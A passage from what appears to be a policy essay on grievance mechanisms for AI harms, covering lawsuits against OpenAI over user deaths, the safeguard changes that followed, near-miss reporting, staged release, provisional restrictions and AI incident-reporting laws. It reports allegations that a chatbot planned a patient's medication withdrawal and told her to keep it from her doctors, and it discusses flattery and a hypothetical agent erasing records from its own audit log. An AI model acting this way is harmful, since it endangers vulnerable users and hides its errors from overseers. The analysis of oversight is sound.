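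In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes the documents behind this claim. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI changed them so that ChatGPT should stay in the conversation but must not encourage or enable self-harm. About two months before the death, OpenAI published a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm, though other parts of its rules still banned encouraging or enabling it.

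The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, calls the 2024 rules contradictory, but a chatbot can obey both by staying in the conversation and never helping with self-harm. The second rule still requires much more judgement than a refusal does, especially over hundreds of messages. The lawyers also say OpenAI made the change to keep people using ChatGPT. That remains unproven, and the change also has a plausible safety reason, the same one that counts against ending such conversations automatically. Under the payments panel's procedure, the change would have had to meet the higher threshold for relaxing a rule.

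### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025, arguing that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted parts of the chats without enough context.

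Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company also blamed misuse, citing terms of service that forbid users from seeking advice about self-harm. Edelson replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The argument about causation is serious, because ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it told them. A death after a long conversation therefore doesn't show that the conversation caused it. The hundred referrals are harder to interpret. They show that the safeguards often worked, but they are also compatible with the weakness OpenAI had described in August, in which ChatGPT answers well at first and badly later. The argument about misuse seems weaker, at least outside a courtroom, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to people who express suicidal thoughts and so clearly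 expects such conversations.

### How long the changes took

OpenAI made several changes after the Raine suit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company presented a 120-day plan within a week of the suit. The table shows when five of the changes were made, counting from 26 August 2025.

| Change | Announced or introduced | Time since the suit |
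|---|---|---|
| Sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently | 2 September 2025 | 1 week |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | At most 5 weeks |
| Revised behaviour rules, and a model with measured improvements | 27 October 2025 | 9 weeks |
| Behaviour rules for users under 18 | 18 December 2025 | 16 weeks |
| Notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones | 14 May 2026 | 37 weeks |

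The suit may not have caused all of these changes. Thubron attributes several of them to it, but OpenAI wrote in August that it had already planned to publish more about this work. Judging by the dates, a 12-week fix seems a reasonable assumption for a motivated company, but some fixes take much longer. OpenAI was already researching how to keep safeguards working across several conversations in August 2025, and it announced the notes almost nine months later.

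The improvements seem real, though the figures are OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in actual use. In automated grading of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, 91 per cent of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77 per cent. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard itself is uncertain.

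OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent, but doesn't give the starting level. The share of safe responses could have risen from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave one in ten unsafe, or from 20 to 30 per cent, which would leave seven in ten unsafe.

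### The lawsuits of 2026

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. The decision was procedural and did not settle whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

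Two later suits concern deaths that came after OpenAI had begun changing its safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, four months after OpenAI published its rules for users under 18. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegation that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody warned his parents or the authorities. If this is true, the system may have failed to follow adequate rules, or the rules may still have required too little. Determining which would require an investigation with access to the chats.

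A fix that takes 12 weeks could not have saved him even if somebody had complained the same night. Only a response to his own case, such as a call to his parents, could have come in time. OpenAI notifies parents through its parental controls, but in August 2025 it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of concern for users' privacy. That concern is legitimate, because people might stop talking about suicidal thoughts if they expected the police to come.

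The other suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, planned the withdrawal and encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she reportedly died and the day before anyone found her. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports OpenAI's reply that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

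The Wan family also blames the rules themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family points out in its suit that OpenAI's published rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that medication advice deserved the same firm limit. Of the allegations in these three cases, this one comes closest to a complaint that the specification permitted the harm.

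The table shows how long after each death the family sued.

| Person | Death | Lawsuit | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 |
| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 175 |
| Bowen Wan | About 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | About 257 |

A good grievance mechanism would be faster, since relatives could use it without lawyers. But they would still have to grieve, find the conversations and work out what had happened. The 20-week delay in the earlier calculation is close to the shortest of these three.

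Public authorities can sue even when no injured person comes forward. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and the suits also cover children's data. Such suits could help with harms that have no identifiable complainant, though these rely largely on harms that are already known.

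On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

### Complaints as early warnings

Complaints about lesser harms can still warn of graver ones. A gap in the notice rule that could lead to a death in a cold flat will usually cause many late rent payments first. If the company closes the gap because of the late rent, it may prevent the death without anyone knowing.

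We can test this with the same formula. Suppose the 74 harms in the first example are late rent payments, and the gap causes one death for every hundred of them. The expected number of deaths before the fix is then 0.74, and the chance that nobody dies is $0.99^{74}$, or slightly under half. That chance is about 93 per cent with one death for every thousand late payments, and almost zero with one for every ten. Acting on the first upheld complaint would cut the expected number of late payments to 34 and, at one death per hundred, raise the chance that nobody dies to about 71 per cent.

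Early warnings from lesser harms can prevent many deaths, but only if those harms share a cause with the graver ones, are much more common, and lead people to complain. The company also has to consider worse harms than the one in the complaint. After a complaint about late rent, an analyst should ask how the behavior in the trace would have affected someone with no savings or a serious illness.

GPT-4o illustrates that last condition. Complaints about its flattering April 2025 update included that it approved of decisions to stop taking medication. If the Wan family's allegations are right, a later version of the model was still helping someone stop her medication about nine months later, in January 2026. OpenAI had fixed the excessive flattery, but apparently not everything that could produce the same kind of advice.

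Complaints about feared harms can also work, at least when someone can see the danger coming. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May. The order came the week after she sued and required no change to any general rule. But she knew who threatened her and how, whereas the hospital patient didn't know that a letter was waiting at home.

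Users often don't experience the lesser harm as a harm. In the Habib case, the family describes three months of conversations about philosophy before the explicit question about suicide. A teenager who finds such conversations absorbing has no reason to complain about them, and parents can't complain about conversations they can't see.

OpenAI's own measurements detected far more warning signs than complaints could. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, and the same share of them would be about 1.35 million people a week. Such conversations are hard to detect reliably, and many will have ended with good advice. Even so, a company that can measure them can learn of the risk without waiting for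 a bereaved family to complain.

Harms that would disable the complaint process may not be preceded by lesser harms that people could complain about. A payments agent that could edit the log might never do so during years of ordinary work. If it then erased a month of suspensions from the log, claimants would call about their missing money, and staff would reject their complaints because the log showed no suspensions.

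## Protecting against irremediable harms without waiting for complaints

Engineers can see without waiting for a complaint that letting an agent edit the log is dangerous. They can give the agent read-only access before it handles its first claim.

### Rules written before launch

The drafters can put rules like this in the rights floor from the start. To find them, the drafters could list every action the agent can take, ask what harm each might cause if taken by mistake, and check whether the company could fully repair that harm. A mistaken suspension usually leads to late rent in July but could lead to a death in a cold flat in January. The floor might therefore include the conditional norm (winter flag, suspend, conversation), which would prevent the agent from suspending the payment after a flag raised in winter until a caseworker had spoken to the claimant.

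Tests of an AI model won't show which of its mistakes would be permanent. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a method, based on the Guiding Principles, for scoring models. Its metrics cover how likely, grave and widespread a harm is, but not whether anyone can remedy it, because that depends on the organisation using the model. For instance, an editor may correct an AI-written news story before publication. The ministry therefore has to judge for itself which of the agent's mistakes it could undo, and how quickly.

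Such rules take up caseworkers' time even when nothing goes wrong. If the agent raises 2,000 winter flags and each conversation takes half an hour, caseworkers spend 1,000 hours on them. When such rules fail, it is usually because their drafters, like those of the notice rule, protected people only against harms they could imagine.

Some uses of AI may be too dangerous to allow under any rule. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights called for international red lines against real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and other practices it considers fundamentally incompatible with human rights. Its complaint that current legislation sets no absolute limits seems too strong, since the EU's AI Act already bans some practices, including social scoring. But the Working Group also found that the Act lets companies export banned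 systems and contains broad exceptions for some high-risk sectors. Prohibitions usually fail because of exceptions, and they also stop harmless uses.

Welfare decisions are not on the Working Group's list. For social protection, it recommends specific limits and safeguards, and a ban on any system that can't comply with human rights standards. That ban would cover the payments agent if every workable version kept cutting off payments to people in hospital.

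### The value of waiting

Most decisions about the agent are less clear-cut, and the ministry will know more in a year than it does now. Arrow and Fisher's (1974) *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* showed why this matters when a choice is irreversible. Sunstein's (2008) *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still cut it down after learning that it is worth little, but if they cut it down, they can't get it back after learning that it was precious. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because it lets them use what they learn.

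Suppose the ministry is considering closing its local offices and leaving all suspensions to the agent. This would save £10m a year, but the experienced caseworkers would leave permanently. There is a 70 per cent chance that the agent is safe and a 30 per cent chance that it regularly cuts off people in hospital, which the ministry counts as £25m of harm a year. The table shows the results over two years, assuming the ministry learns after one year whether the agent is safe.

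| Choice | If the agent is safe | If it is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the offices now | £20m | −£30m | £5m |
| Keep them open for good | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Decide after a year | £10m | £0 | £7m |

A ministry that compared only the first two rows would close the offices, but waiting is worth £2m more than the better of the two immediate choices. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this gain as the quasi-option value.

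The result depends heavily on how the ministry values the harm. If it valued the harm at £20m a year instead of £25m, closing the offices now would be worth £8m and waiting would still be worth £7m. The OECD reports a similar finding from a study of forests in Costa Rica, where option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

Some losses may not belong in such a sum. Sunstein distinguishes the economic idea of irreversibility from an ethical one, in which what people lose is unique and can't be measured on the same scale as money. A death fits the ethical idea better. For deaths, it is more honest to set a rule in the rights floor than to use a price that an official can adjust to get a different answer.

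### Precaution also has victims

Sunstein points out that every option in a decision often carries a risk of irreversible loss. Cutting fossil fuel use, for example, may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own risk of permanent harm. A rule that forbids any action that might cause irreversible harm may therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing.

The winter rule has this problem because it takes caseworkers' time away from new claims. If caseworkers spend 1,000 hours on conversations about flags, and each new claim takes two hours, 500 people wait longer for their first payment. Some of them may also be cold or behind on rent. They are harder to notice because nobody took a payment away from them.

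Precaution can still be justified. Sunstein compares the losses on both sides and concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify much larger investments in cutting emissions. The ministry should make the same comparison and ask which losses it can reverse. It can write off an overpayment and hire temporary staff to process new claims. If it does neither, its precaution moves the harm to other people.

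### Staged release

Waiting helps only if the ministry learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption doesn't fit the payments agent, because a ministry that leaves it switched off for a year will learn little about who doesn't open letters. In the example, waiting without learning would be worth only £2.5m.

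In a *staged release*, the ministry could get the information by having the agent handle, say, 5 per cent of claims in the first year while the offices stay open. If the agent turned out to be unsafe, it would do about £1.25m of harm. That possibility lowers the value of waiting from £7m to about £6.6m, but waiting is still better than closing the offices now. The ministry would then move to 25 per cent and later to all claims, but only if the measured harm stayed below a limit it had set in advance.

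Complaints are a poor way to measure that harm. In the earlier example, there were two harms a week, and it took 50 harms on average to produce five upheld complaints. At 5 per cent of the volume, 50 harms would take almost ten years to occur. The ministry should instead telephone everyone whose payment the agent stops during the first stage, which is feasible only because there are so few of them.

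Even then, a trial can miss rare harms. If one suspension in 10,000 leads to a death, a trial with 1,000 suspensions has a 90 per cent chance of including no such deaths. Trials also mislead when they take place in the best-run offices or end before winter. Once the ministry has announced a date for the national launch, officials may treat each stage as a formality.

### Near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

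NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the agency opened in April 1976 to collect confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. It has sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

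People have a good reason to report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they did so inadvertently and reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender and destroys the original report, and it says that nobody's identity has ever leaked.

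Some reports contributed considerably to a new rule, the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. Others lead to small repairs. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that such changes prevented.

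The payments agent would produce near misses too. A caseworker might cancel a suspension after recognising the name of someone in hospital, or a daughter might find the letter the day before the money was due to stop. Staff could report these cases to a body outside the company and the ministry, with similar protection for honest mistakes. The ministry could also search the log for suspensions reversed within two days. Near-miss reports should stay separate from complaints, which can't be anonymous if the company is to pay a remedy.

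Such a system takes analysts' time and lets some careless people go unpunished. When it fails, it is usually because nobody acts on the reports. NASA can't order fixes, and the FAA has ignored warnings in its own data. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft in recent years, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns about the lack of separation between the helicopter route and the approach to one runway.

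The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that managers had discouraged staff from reporting some problems because the reports made the facility "look bad". Changing the route was not technically difficult, since officials announced changes within weeks of the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, listed the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) explains that the NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, but can't force anyone to adopt them. Shepardson's *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the NTSB considered the FAA's answers to 11 of the 33 unacceptable. An alert about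 the payments agent should therefore require the panel to vote on an amendment within the same fixed time as an upheld complaint does.

### Fears, and people who can't complain

A claimant with an operation next month can complain before losing any money. If the feared harm is irremediable, the company should protect that claimant's account and search the same day for others in the same position, since most of them won't have thought of calling. Some of these searches will find nothing, and the approach fails when nobody foresees the harm.

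Other people can't complain because they are unconscious, very young or dead. An independent advocate could act for them, with access to the log and the right to request reviews without naming a victim. Suppose 10,000 claimants lost a payment last year and 130 died within three months, while the death rate among similar claimants who kept their payments would predict 100. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but there could be an innocent explanation. Very ill people are more likely to die and less likely to answer letters, which could lead to their losing a payment. The figures are reason enough to investigate the individual cases, but they don't show that the agent caused any of the deaths.

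This requires matching welfare records with death records, which is a serious intrusion and needs a legal basis. An advocate can also misjudge what claimants want, for example by opposing every automated decision when many of them would prefer a quick answer. Regular meetings with claimants' groups would reduce that risk.

### Suspending first and investigating afterwards

Courts often have to act before they know who is right. In the United States, a court will grant a preliminary injunction, which holds until the case ends, if the person asking for it shows that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on naval sonar exercises that environmental groups said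 would harm whales. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

English courts set a lower initial bar. They ask whether there is a serious question to be tried, then whether money would be an adequate remedy for either side, and then where the balance of convenience lies. The lower bar suits a complaint mechanism better, because a claimant who hasn't seen the company's log can rarely show that they are likely to win.

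An adapted test for the payments agent could have four parts:

1. There is a credible account of a harm, and the log doesn't contradict it.
2. If the account is right, other people could suffer an irremediable harm before the investigation ends.
3. That danger outweighs the harm a restriction would do to others.
4. No narrower restriction would prevent it.

Suppose a daughter reports in January that her father died in a cold flat after his payment stopped. The log shows a flag, a notice, no reply and a suspension. A duty officer from the standing outside body has 24 hours to decide. Shutting down the whole agent would fail the fourth part, so the officer bars the agent from suspending payments to anyone who hasn't replied, and sends those cases to caseworkers.

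The earlier example had 300 such cases a quarter, or about 92 in four weeks. If each person were overpaid by at most £400 in that time, the overpayments would total at most about £37,000, excluding the caseworkers' hours. If the ministry values preventing a death at £2m, the restriction is worthwhile if it has at least about a 2 per cent chance of preventing one.

The restriction is also easy to verify because it only makes the gate refuse more suspensions, so every proof that the agent never makes a forbidden suspension still holds. A rule that *requires* a suspension by some date would need an exemption. Engineers should build and test the restricted mode before launch, because the usual failure is discovering in an emergency that nobody can restrict the system without stopping all payments. The restriction can also fail because the officer who can impose it never does, for fear of blame.

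### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

The duty officer's power rests on a rule that a single credible case is enough to tighten a protection immediately and provisionally. Loosening one always requires a full review and the panel's higher majority, because wrongly suspending a protection can do far more damage than a needless delay.

People can abuse provisional restrictions. A group that opposes all automated decisions could bring one plausible case a month. If each led to a 30-day restriction, the agent would be out of action all year, even though no panel had voted for that. The company could also volunteer for a provisional restriction whenever a permanent amendment looked likely, then argue that the problem had gone away.

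The formal definition of strengthening can also be abused because it depends only on which behaviours a rule forbids, not on whom those behaviours affect. "Do not pay until the claimant has confirmed their identity" forbids more than the old rules did, so it counts as a strengthening, yet it would stop the income of everyone who doesn't answer. A ministry that wanted to save money could introduce it overnight as an emergency protection. The quick procedure should therefore cover only restrictions on actions that harm claimants, such as suspending, reducing or reclaiming a payment.

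Expiry dates limit the other abuses. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order that a judge grants without hearing the other side normally lapses within 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause. For the payments agent, a provisional restriction could lapse after 30 days unless the investigator has upheld the complaint and traced the harm to the specification. In that case, the restriction would continue until the panel's vote, which has its own deadline. A second complaint about the same sequence of events couldn't restart the 30 days without new evidence.

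If a restriction has an expiry date, the company could delay handing over its records until the restriction lapses, so the countdown should pause while the company owes the investigator evidence. When a restriction lapses, the specification returns to a version that has already been through a full review, so the expiry doesn't weaken a protection without review. The officer should publish the reasons whether or not the restriction lapses. If nine restrictions in ten lapse without an upheld complaint, the test for imposing them is probably too lenient.

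### Incident-reporting laws

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents whether or not anyone complains. The table shows the main duties in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury from losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
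| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Doubtful before December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply |
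| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |

Article 73 would help a revision loop most. Because the payments agent would count as high-risk, a death in a cold flat could lead to a report even if no relative complained. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. A company that restricts the payments agent in an emergency should therefore tell the authorities first and keep a copy of the version that was running.

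California's law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers, and to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A relative or an advice centre could therefore put an incident on record without the company's cooperation, though the reports themselves stay confidential.

The thresholds in the American laws are far too high to cover the payments example. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage in a single incident. One death after a stopped payment would probably not count, even if the agent ran on a frontier model. The OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal, which is not known to have injured anyone, probably would not count either.

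None of these reporting duties entitles the injured person to a remedy, or the person who reports an incident to a decision on the rule behind it. "Corrective action" under the AI Act comes closest to an amendment of the specification, but the provider chooses the action, and retraining the agent without changing the specification might be enough. The laws mostly don't cover near misses, though California's does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases a catastrophic risk. None of them requires a report when a caseworker stops a wrongful suspension just in time, so the ministry would have to write that duty into its contract with the company.
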